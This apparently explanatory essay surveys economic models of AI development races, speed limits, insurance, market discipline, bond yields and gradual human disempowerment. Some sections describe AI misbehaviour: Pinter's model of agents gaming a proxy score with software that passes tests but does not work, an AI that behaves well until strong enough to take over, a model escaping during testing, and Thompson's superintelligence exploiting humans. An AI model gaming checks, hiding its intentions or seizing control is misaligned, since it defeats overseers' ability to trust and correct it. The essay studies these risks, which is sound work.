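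Between the cutoffs, both companies prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone, so each has to expect the other to slow down too. They can support that expectation by keeping level with safety and threatening to race forever once either breaks away. Above the upper cutoff, the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because the companies give up less by waiting for it. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 2% and 4%. Pacing is also easier to sustain when the companies are more patient. But restraint can come too late, because a leader already far above the threshold would have to wait so long that it prefers to keep racing.

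The threat works only if a company notices that its rival has sped up. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also considered a delay between development and deployment. A company that secretly speeds up builds a lead throughout the delay and keeps it after its rival finds out. With the growth rates above, a hazard of 6% a year and a discount rate of 15%, their formula implies that companies can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than about two years. If the hazard is 5.5%, the limit falls to about one year. Rivals would find out sooner if outside inspectors reported on unreleased models.

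Information helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because companies can use it to enforce a truce. It did harm in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams could use it only to judge how much safety to sacrifice.

There is also a little evidence about how people behave in such games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but added to a risk capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early momentum, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe behaviour, which attitudes to risk alone couldn't explain. But each participant built up their own risk, so the experiment shows how rivalry affects caution without testing how people treat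 a shared catastrophe.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The economist Gan (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much competition speeds up AI development, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan models three companies through a takeoff period that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers use the rest.

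In a race between three companies, a catastrophe at any one destroys all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds. A company a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. Slowing down leaves more time for safety research, and each year of research cuts the later danger by about 64%, but it also means living longer with dangerous models.

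| Situation | Share spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They still compete for the prize, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one share for everyone | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

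The first and last rows differ because of how companies weigh a month of delay. Without a common rule, a company that waits a month loses 0.25% of its value because its earnings arrive later, and another 2.5% because it loses ground to its competitors. It bears only a third of the losses that its speed imposes on the three companies, so it accepts the delay only if the total hazard falls by at least three times its own 2.75% loss, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, nobody loses ground and the companies count the whole hazard, so they accept another month if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

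Gan divides the extra danger between the contest for the prize and the externality, which is each company's neglect of the harm it does to the others. The split depends on which one a regulator removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap with the common rule. If the regulator removes the externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. The order matters because the externality triples whatever reason a company has to hurry, including the prize.

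### What the estimate assumes

The 75% is an assumption. Gan took it from a worked example by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, along with the three companies, the 18 months and a 40% risk if outsiders assess each company and the government caps the danger. Gan calls these numbers judgments and treats them as a scenario. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model is therefore not evidence that real companies race this hard, and the large role of the contest follows partly from that choice.

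If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a rule shared by all the companies still lowers it to about 4%, but the contest for the prize accounts for less of the gap, 69% if it is counted first and 44% on average. If the chance is below about 12%, the companies would spend at least half their computing power on capability even without a prize. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers fall in that range, at 5% to 10%. But those surveys didn't ask about a takeoff at full speed, and people who gave 5% overall might give a higher number for that case.

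A slower takeoff changes the results less. If racing companies needed 36 months instead of 18, they would take 84 months under the common rule, which would cut the risk from 75% to 4%.

The model's results depend much more on whether delay makes AI safer. If safety research made no progress, slowing down would only prolong the danger, so racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. Gan assumes half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, so that half continues however slowly capability advances. Researchers who think they can learn to control a powerful AI only by studying one would expect a long delay to help much less.

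### Common rules and open publication

It is hard to imagine a rule that would limit three companies to using 0.06% of their computing power on capability research for almost six years, but milder rules would still help in the model. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, companies would use 7.7% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47% instead of 75%.

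Regulators would also need something they could measure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses limits on capability, which outside evaluators could check on unreleased models. Another option is to let companies automate their own research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. That would slow the feedback loop in which better models help build still better ones, and give people longer to examine a model before it helped design its successor.

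In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe by only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If a single company drops to 0.06%, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals slow down in response to a convincing commitment and everyone may end up better off. Gan finds that, near the starting point, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps regardless of who wins, and otherwise speed up.

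Requiring more safety research doesn't remove the pressure either. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, they would put all the rest into capability. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. For this reason, Gan doubts that the safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no speed limit, would slow the race.

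Gan's other remedy is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, so none would gain by racing the others. Each company's research would also bring transformative AI sooner for everyone and raise everyone's risk in the same proportion, so each company would weigh the full danger against the benefit of arriving sooner. In the model, research slows to the same pace as under the common rule.

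Publication would work less well in practice than in the model, as Gan acknowledges. Companies would keep some research private or publish it late, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish. Criminals would also read it, a danger the model leaves out. Rivals may be able to share research more selectively. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

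### What delay would cost

These models mostly measure what the companies lose in a catastrophe and largely leave out what everyone else loses by waiting. Advanced AI might cure diseases and make poor countries rich. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that general-purpose AI is already useful in healthcare, science and education. It also warns that governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work, though waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people unprotected.

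About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent every death once the takeoff period was over, which is a very generous assumption, extending that period from 18 months to 69 would lead to about 255 million more deaths, or 3% of the people alive. By this rough calculation, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 3 percentage points. Gan's common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 points in the main scenario, although a catastrophe in the model needn't kill everyone. If AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.3 points would be enough. But someone who thinks the total risk at full speed is 2%, and also expects AI to end disease and ageing, should reject a delay this long.

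Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on whose lives are at stake. A frail woman with a 10% chance of dying each year has a 36% chance of dying during the extra 51 months, which is less than the 69 percentage points she would gain in safety. If the danger at full speed is instead 25%, Gan's formulas imply a delay of about 30 months. She would then have a 23% chance of dying during the delay and would gain 21 points in safety. If she cared only about herself and expected AI to save her, she would narrowly prefer the race, but her grandchildren would prefer the delay.

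Customers might do better under a speed limit than these numbers suggest, because companies would have more computing power left to run their existing models. But waiting may make agreement harder. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that coordination is easier while only a handful of companies are at the frontier, and that their number may grow. This is a reason to begin the dangerous period early, but it also makes moving slowly through that period more important.

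### Foreign rivals

The most common objection to a speed limit is that another country would ignore it. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in a race with China. On this view, the United States and China are in the same position as Alder and Birch, but they are competing for military power.

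Gan's results cover only the three companies, not foreign ones. Suppose a Chinese company is a year behind and takes 18 months to get through the takeoff period. It would finish after 30 months, when American companies following a 69-month rule would still have more than three years to go. An American rule might last only about a year before the government had to choose between dropping it and losing the lead. The version with a 12-month limit is a better guide to what one country could achieve alone, and even its 47% leaves out any danger from the Chinese system.

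*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that racing makes the other side more likely to race too, and that people overestimate what the winner would gain. Some theoretical work suggests that a rival might hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a country that is behind and only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But few people in Washington would call China only moderately hostile, and *The Suicide Region* (Tan) starts from the observation that the US and China are both accelerating their investment while acknowledging the danger. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) finds little sign of an arms control agreement.

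A common rule for both countries would answer the objection if each could check that the other was following it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal under which each country would regulate its own companies and every country could verify the results. It estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. The people who proposed the plan give something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and one of them thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even then.

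### Rules that protect incumbents

Adam Smith warned that when people in the same trade meet, the conversation tends to end in "a conspiracy against the public". A speed limit would require AI companies to agree with one another, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who expect intervention mainly to protect established firms and their profits. Holding every company to the same pace also tends to benefit those already ahead, because it preserves the current ranking.

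The models partly support these critics. The common rule in Gan's paper is the speed that maximises the three companies' joint profits, which is what a cartel would choose. It leaves out customers, who might want better AI models sooner, and the billions of people who own no shares but would die in a catastrophe. The best speed for the public could therefore be faster or slower. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers can make the race safer, which companies could use to justify buying their rivals. Bueno de Mesquita says that companies may support common rules because the rules relieve them of pressure to sacrifice safety, so their support isn't necessarily public-spirited.

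A rule that benefits the companies it restricts can still prevent a catastrophe. Alder and Birch, for example, would both profit from a ban on going fast. The rule's terms determine how much the public pays for that protection. Gan recommends treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A limit on only the most advanced research would leave a small company free to catch up and undercut the leaders' prices. Requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence would keep the small company out and might do little to slow the leaders.

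## Whether customers, insurers and prices can keep AI safe

A speed limit on AI development requires a government or an agreement between rivals. People who distrust both can point out that AI companies already depend on others who may make carelessness expensive. Customers can leave, insurers can raise premiums and investors can sell their shares. This kind of restraint, called market discipline, doesn't need a government order. It works only if the people harmed by dangerous AI, or someone who has to compensate them, can make the company pay.

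### Customers who want reliable AI

A bank loses money if its customer-service chatbot invents rules about overdrafts. The bank will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, so developers have a reason to prevent them. In a 2019 paper on cooperation in AI development, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield accepted that markets can reward responsible companies in this way, but argued that competition could still lead companies to invest too little in safety. The reward also depends on customers caring about safety and being able to judge it.

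*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) calculates how much safety such customers would bring about. In its example, several travel agencies use a chatbot from the same AI developer. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine. The developer can pay for extra safety training that helps every agency, and each agency can pay for extra training that helps only itself.

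The agencies tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing when customers switch agencies. Suppose there are five agencies, their services are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves accident costs. If the agencies do the extra training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that each will use about 1.9 times as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit. That is also 9% more than would maximise "market welfare", which adds the customers' benefits to the companies' profits. More competition doesn't always increase safety, though, because it leaves each agency with fewer customers to spread the cost over.

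The developer, by contrast, may spend too little. Suppose an improvement costs it $3 million and is worth $1 million to each of the five agencies. If the developer can capture only 40% of that $5 million when it negotiates fees, it would earn only $2 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. Together, the agencies would gladly pay the missing $1 million, but each one bargains with the developer separately. A legal minimum for safety could help, although Tsoy finds that a very strict one might drive the developer out of the market.

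The result about the agencies is less reassuring than it sounds. Tsoy's main measure of welfare doesn't directly count accidents' harm to customers, so spending above the "optimum" may not be excessive. The model also leaves out catastrophes and covers only lower-impact errors, which become predictably rarer as developers add training data.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains why customers are unlikely to fill that gap. It distinguishes accidents that harm a product's customers from those that harm other people. Customers complain about the first kind, and a developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would win business from its rivals. But a model could escape during testing and commit crimes on other people's computers before any customer has bought it. Even when customers could be among the victims, they have little evidence for choosing one developer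 over another if the disaster has never happened.

### Companies that can't pay for a disaster

Courts can make a company compensate people who were never its customers, but only up to what the company owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the damage it might cause. Suppose a company with assets of $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the owners can't lose more than their $1 billion, so they expect to lose only $10 million. If a precaution costing $80 million a year halved the risk, it would reduce the expected damage by $250 million a year but the owners' expected loss by only $5 million, so the owners would reject it.

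Compulsory insurance can change the decision. If the company must carry $20 billion of cover, an insurer has to charge at least $200 million a year to break even. An insurer that can verify the precaution will halve the premium, so the company spends $80 million to save $100 million. The company wouldn't buy this much insurance voluntarily, because most of it protects other people. According to Trout, studies of environmental damage find strong evidence that judgment-proof companies take too little care and that compulsory insurance can help.

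Insurance can also make companies more careless (economists call this moral hazard), since someone else pays for their accidents. Insurers try to limit this by inspecting their clients, refusing to cover the riskiest companies and leaving clients to pay part of each loss. Some also invest in safety themselves, as American car insurers do by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings. Insurance makes an industry safer only if these efforts prevent more harm than the carelessness causes.

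Trout used to think the main problem with AI companies was that they were judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the damages a court might award, but he changed his mind about the largest ones. He estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay that much themselves. In 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, he thought a $20 billion bill might bankrupt it. Anthropic has since raised four times as much in a single share offering.

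But insurers will cover only up to $20 billion, and an AI disaster could cost far more. A pandemic that started with a misused model might do $10 trillion of damage, which is more than any AI company is worth and about nine times the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers. No company could pay the damages for a disaster of that size, and insurance would barely change companies' incentives.

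### What a specialised insurer could do

Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks two things matter more: the race for market share, and rivals' ability to copy safety research, which leaves each company with only part of the benefit. Founders may also be overconfident, and a disaster at one company could ruin every AI company's reputation, much as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 damaged the whole American nuclear industry.

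An insurer that covered all the leading developers would have better incentives on several of these points. It would pay for an accident at any of them, so it would benefit from safety research whichever company used it. It would also have more practice in assessing rare events, since European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. Trout therefore recommends requiring a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, preferably one that they own jointly.

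Trout doesn't expect this to happen without a law. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for each claim. So the best version of the insurance argument is partly an argument for regulation. He works for a company that insures AI and could gain from such a law, though it did not fund his research.

Insurance gives companies no direct incentive to prevent human extinction. Nobody would be left to make a claim, so insurers have no financial reason to include the risk in their premiums, and one that did would lose business to cheaper rivals. Trout agrees that extinction is uninsurable, but expects that precautions against smaller catastrophes will also make it less likely. That is plausible for better computer security, which helps against both, but less so for an AI system that behaves well until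 it is strong enough to take over, since it might never cause the smaller accidents that insurers learn from. Trout has also suggested that governments charge companies premiums for the risk of uninsurable disasters, which would in effect be a tax.

### Prices that act on the AI itself

Customers and insurers put pressure on companies to control their AI. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether prices could restrain a misaligned AI agent directly. In the model, a company gives an agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some of it for useful work and diverts the rest to raising a proxy score, for example by writing software that passes tests but doesn't really work. The owner knows the agent favors high scores but can't control how it uses the capacity.

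The agent cares about the company's profit as well as its score. It maximises

m × profit + score,

where m is the share of income that people expect to keep after allowing for possible disasters. It diverts capacity until the last unit adds as much to the score as it would have added to expected profit. Extra diversion brings smaller and smaller gains in the score. In Pinter's main example, these gains have halved by the time the agent has diverted a tenth of its capacity.

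If every company's agent diverts more capacity from useful work, companies have less useful AI work for their human programmers to build on, so they want fewer programmers, and wages fall. Because useful AI work is scarcer and the labour that goes with it is cheaper, each extra unit earns more profit. In the example, halving the useful capacity makes the next unit about 74% more valuable. That gives the agent a reason to go back to useful work, even if nobody has noticed the cheating.

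This restraint works only because the agent cares about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything. The restraint also works partly by reducing the pay of people who did nothing wrong.

Shared danger weakens it further. Pinter assumes that total diversion by agents raises the chance of a disaster that hits every company, for example when agents attack computers outside their own firm. Such a disaster destroys income but leaves the agents' scores intact, so as it becomes more likely, m falls and the score becomes more attractive relative to profit. This effect would vanish if a disaster reduced the scores in the same proportion as income.

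### Three outcomes from the same economy

The two forces can produce more than one stable outcome. If agents expect little diversion, they expect companies to keep most of their profits, so they find useful work attractive and divert little. If they expect a lot of diversion, they see profits as precarious and divert a lot. Pinter's main example has three equilibria, meaning outcomes in which the agents' expectations are correct. The output and risk figures below are calculated from his formulas and assume a disaster that destroys 99% of income.

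| Capacity diverted | Output before any disaster (no diversion = 100) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 14% |
| 35% | 92 | 83% |
| 87% | 66 | 99% |

The companies, technology and agents are the same in all three rows. The middle outcome is unstable because agents would move away from it if they expected slightly more or less diversion. Even in the first row, where market discipline works, there is a 14% chance of losing almost everything. Pinter chose these numbers to show that several outcomes are possible. They aren't a forecast, but they show that prices can prevent most of the cheating and still leave an unacceptable danger.

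The good outcome can also disappear suddenly. If the agents cared roughly 18% more about their scores, only the high-diversion outcome would remain. A regulator who had watched diversion rise slowly from 3% might not expect the jump.

### Too much AI, too little AI and more checking

When a company installs more AI capacity, it ignores some of the effects on others. It helps bid up wages, which weakens the restraint on every company's agent. Its own agent's diversion also adds to the shared danger, which gives other agents more reason to divert. In one of Pinter's examples, companies install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people.

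With two industries, the market can install too little AI capacity. Suppose people use software and devices together, and software agents divert much more than device agents. Extra AI capacity in the device industry produces more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Software agents then have more reason to do useful work, and total diversion may fall. In this case, a charge on AI capacity would help in the software industry but do harm in the device industry. An equal charge on both helped in all 27 variations Pinter tried, but only slightly. In the main example, a charge of 10% of the cost of installing extra capacity was worth as much to people as a 0.047% rise in consumption. If customers can easily replace one product with the other, there is no longer a case for more capacity.

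Owners can also pay to check the agents' work, perhaps with hidden tests that make it harder to score well by cheating. In the model, when all companies check more, useful production grows and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the benefit. If there were no shared danger, companies would already be checking slightly too much. With the danger, more checking may or may not be worth its cost. Moving a little money from new capacity to checking helps, because it reduces diversion and the danger without sacrificing useful output.

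Pinter assumes that each agent is too small to affect wages or the shared danger, but a few developers supply the AI for a great many companies. If one system directed the agents at many companies, it would take more account of the disasters it might cause them. It would also factor in that diversion lowers their wage bills, which makes diversion more attractive. Either effect could be larger.

### Parameters supplied by AI models

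Nobody has measured how strongly AI agents prefer scores to profits, so Pinter asked four AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to estimate the missing numbers three times each for 10,000 imaginary software companies. From their central estimates, he calculated that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, and that the yearly chance of a disaster would be between 0.1% and 1.3%. Each of the twelve sets of answers gave a single equilibrium, and the shared danger increased diversion very little.

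These figures are opinions. Pinter asked the models how much agents would divert if there were no shared danger, and the calculation then added only a fraction of a percentage point, so the low diversion comes almost entirely from the models' answers. The models were also judging systems like themselves. Their central estimates describe a disaster that destroys 10% to 20% of income, much milder than the one in the table. When Pinter used the 36 alternative scenarios the models supplied, two gave disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and suggests estimating the model from data on what agents actually do.

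### Superintelligent AI with an interest in human work

Pinter's agents work for companies that humans own. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025), the economist Henry Thompson considers a much worse case, a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for humans and is too strong for any government to punish. He argues that even this AI might find it profitable to leave people alive and fairly productive, for the same reason that a sensible king doesn't take his peasants' seed corn.

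Suppose the AI wants zinc, which humans mine. If it seizes everything, it gets 100 tonnes this year but only 20 tonnes in each later year, because people have little reason to keep mining. If it takes a smaller share, it gets 60 tonnes every year. Suppose also that the AI values a tonne next year as much as δ tonnes now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Seizing everything is then worth 100 + 20δ/(1 − δ), and taking the smaller share is worth 60/(1 − δ). The smaller share is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it doesn't grow old.

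Competition between AI systems may help people further. If several equally strong AIs control different territories, humans can move some of their mining to the territory of whichever AI takes less. Even an AI with only one chance to rob people may have to pay them, because they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, and the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. If it is patient enough, it will pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

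That conclusion depends heavily on the AI needing what humans produce. If it could seize the mines and get 70 tonnes a year from them with its own machines, it would do better by taking everything this year and every year afterwards, and more patience would make seizure even more attractive. Thompson replies that an AI better than humans at everything might still leave mining to them, because its own time is more valuable elsewhere. But people use land and energy that the AI may want, and what they produce may be worth less than the resources that keep them alive. His argument about advance payment has a similar gap, since the AI could steal the mine itself.

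Thompson suggests that if the AI has no use for human goods, people could pay it to do less damage, but it isn't clear what they could offer. He also mentions that rival AIs might agree not to compete for people.

Thompson sets a low standard for a good outcome. He describes the patient AI as a "rational autocrat" and says that his reasoning also covers slavery, in which an owner feeds and educates people to get more work out of them. His argument is a reason to doubt that a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily kill everyone, but it gives no reason to think that competition would lead such an AI to serve public welfare.

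### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Even if markets can't prevent a disaster, market prices might provide warning of one. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People have less reason to save if they expect to be dead in ten years or much richer, and those who expect to be richer also have more reason to borrow. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest to attract money.

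A simple version of the theory makes the real interest rate roughly equal to

impatience + yearly chance of "doom" or "bliss" + γ × growth.

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later. "Doom" is extinction, "bliss" is abundance so great that money no longer matters, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and the economy grows by 2% a year, the interest rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if investors expect either 10% growth, or 2% growth and an 8% chance of extinction each year.

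In early 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was badly wrong. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), based the argument on standard financial theory. AI has advanced very quickly since then, but less than four years of progress can't settle a forecast that covers 30 to 50 years.

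Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Whether people want to borrow depends partly on what they expect to gain from growth. Someone who expects AI to provide excellent free medical advice in 2040, but not a cheaper house, may have little reason to borrow today.

### Why yields fell when new models came out

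A more direct test is to see how interest rates change when investors get news about AI. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined the yields, or interest rates, on US government bonds around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still lower 15 trading days after the release. In a simple version of the paper's model, such a fall means that investors had lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.13 percentage points, or had come to expect slightly less growth.

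The newest version of the study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), covers 30 releases from November 2022 to December 2025. It again finds that long-term yields fell around these releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the rate of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. If faster progress brings either rapid growth or extinction closer, yields should have risen.

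Perhaps investors thought that better AI would slow growth or make extreme outcomes less likely. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that investors had become more pessimistic about growth. Yields could also have fallen because people who fear losing their jobs to AI save more, even if they expect the economy as a whole to grow. Other news may also have moved yields around some of the releases, although Andrews and Farboodi found the falls statistically significant in tests designed for small samples. The evidence suggests that investors care about AI, but it doesn't show what they expect from it.

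### Why no investment pays out after extinction

Better data wouldn't fully solve the problem. In the model that Andrews and Farboodi use, expecting extinction affects prices in exactly the same way as expecting paradise, because money is useless after either one. A government that saw interest rates rise to 11% couldn't tell from the rise which one investors expected.

Share prices are no easier to interpret. An AI company might become very profitable by replacing workers slightly more cheaply, without adding much to economic growth, so its shares could rise even if investors didn't expect transformative AI. They could also rise if investors thought its products might kill everyone. Suppose an investor puts the chance of extinction at 20% and is choosing between shares in Anthropic and a biscuit maker. Both will be worthless to her if everyone dies, so she compares them only in the other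 80% of cases. If Anthropic would earn more in those cases, she buys Anthropic. So the record demand for its shares in November isn't evidence that investors think its work is safe.

Markets usually gather information by paying people who turn out to be right, but they can't do this for predictions of extinction. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone in 2035 can still, for example, bet against long-term bonds. She profits if other investors come to agree with her by 2030 and bond prices fall. If they don't, she never gets to spend any winnings, even though she was right.

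Share prices can give better warning of disasters that investors would survive than of ones that would kill them. Someone who expected a serious accident at an AI company could bet against its shares and collect afterwards. But such bets don't always come early enough to prevent the accident. Investors marked down Morton Thiokol's shares only after Challenger exploded, though they did so within minutes.

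## What markets serve when they need fewer people

Customers, insurers and investors can restrain an AI company only if they have money that it wants. Most people get their money by working. If AI did nearly all the work, companies would have much less reason to serve most people, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make this argument about the economy, culture and the state in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think all three serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or boycotting, and partly because all three have always needed human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy run without human work.

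### From wages to spending

About 60% of US income goes to workers, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee to earn wages, and workers spend their wages on things like coffee. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could break this circle.

Markets need fewer people when AI replaces labour. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. AI may be able to do that work too. Companies can copy an AI model but not an expert, so companies that keep people in jobs AI does better will lose to rivals. People may also stop training for professions they expect AI to take over, which makes companies need AI more. Income then goes to the machines' owners instead of to workers. Spending follows income, so companies make what the people (or AI systems) with money will buy.

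Imagine a town of 100 people who all work for the same wage. Ten of them also own all the companies, in equal shares.

| | Before AI | With AI, total income triples | With AI, total income grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $10 million | $30 million | $100 million |
| Labour's share | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Wage per person | $60,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Share of income going to the 90 non-owners | 54% | 9% | 9% |

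If the town's income triples, the 90 non-owners earn half as much as before. If it grows tenfold, they earn two thirds more. In both cases, their share of the town's income falls from 54% to 9%. This matters most for things that nobody can make more of, such as land. If everyone spends the same fraction of their income on land, each non-owner ends up with a sixth as much land as before, whether wages rose or fell.

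In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because others outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Someone with $30,000 could be in that position if data centres drove up the price of electricity and farmland.

In all three columns, though, people receive all the income. Ten rich owners may want very different things than their neighbours do, but they are human, so the town still produces what humans want. Production could stop serving people altogether only if something other than people controlled the spending.

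### An economy with no customers

Scott Alexander imagined how that might happen in a 2016 thought experiment, *Ascended Economy?* A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each change is profitable. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing without serving anybody.

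In a simpler version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. This is physically possible. If a tonne of steel makes one robot, and a robot digs up enough ore for two tonnes before it wears out, the number of robots doubles with every generation. Economic statistics would count this as growth because they treat new machines as investment, so an economy that used all its output to build more machines could grow quickly with no consumption at all.

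It is hard to explain why anyone would let this continue, since the robots have owners who could sell some of them and spend the money on themselves. Alexander raised this objection himself. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to people and later ones sold to those companies, so all of them should ultimately serve human demand. He also thought every chain of shareholders should end with a person, though he wasn't certain of this.

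Alexander thought an economy might still drift away from serving people by accident, if a hundred layers of companies each slightly misjudged what the layer below wanted. If each layer preserved 99% of the original purpose, 37% would remain after a hundred layers, and if each preserved 95%, less than 1% would. But real customers stop paying for things they don't want, which should correct many of these errors. An economy with no final consumer is therefore coherent, but it needs owners who never want to spend the proceeds, or who can't. Alexander didn't expect to see one, because he thought superintelligence would arrive first and change everything.

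### Software that copies itself

Human ownership may protect people less than this suggests. In Ely and Szentes's model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people own every company and all the electricity but can still end up with nothing to consume.

Companies in the model use machines that wear out after one round of production. The owner decides how much electricity a machine gets, but the machine's software determines what it makes. Each machine first makes some number of copies of itself, including the software, and then uses any remaining capacity to make consumer goods. Suppose a machine can make three things per round. The best machine for people makes one copy, to replace itself, and two consumer goods. Now suppose an error in the software produces a few machines that make 1.1 copies on average and 1.9 consumer goods. If they start as one machine in a thousand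 and keep growing at that rate, they will outnumber the normal ones after 73 rounds.

Prices can prevent this if buyers know exactly what software each machine runs. The price of the faulty type can then fall to zero, so its owner loses money by powering it, because it makes 1.1 worthless copies of itself before it makes anything else. The faulty machines get too little electricity and die out. Ely and Szentes prove that such prices exist, but not that a market would reach them. Supply could also equal demand if every machine had the same price, but then the faulty machines would spread.

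Prices fail if buyers' information is even slightly imperfect. Suppose buyers see a count of each machine's copies that can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with the likelihood of an error falling steadily to zero as its size approaches 0.1. No normal machine can have a count above 1.1, so buyers scrap all the copies from any machine that does. A machine that makes 1.05 copies exceeds this limit 12.5% of the time. On average 0.92 of its copies survive, so its line dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies exceeds the limit only 0.5% of the time, and on average 1.005 of its copies survive, so its line spreads.

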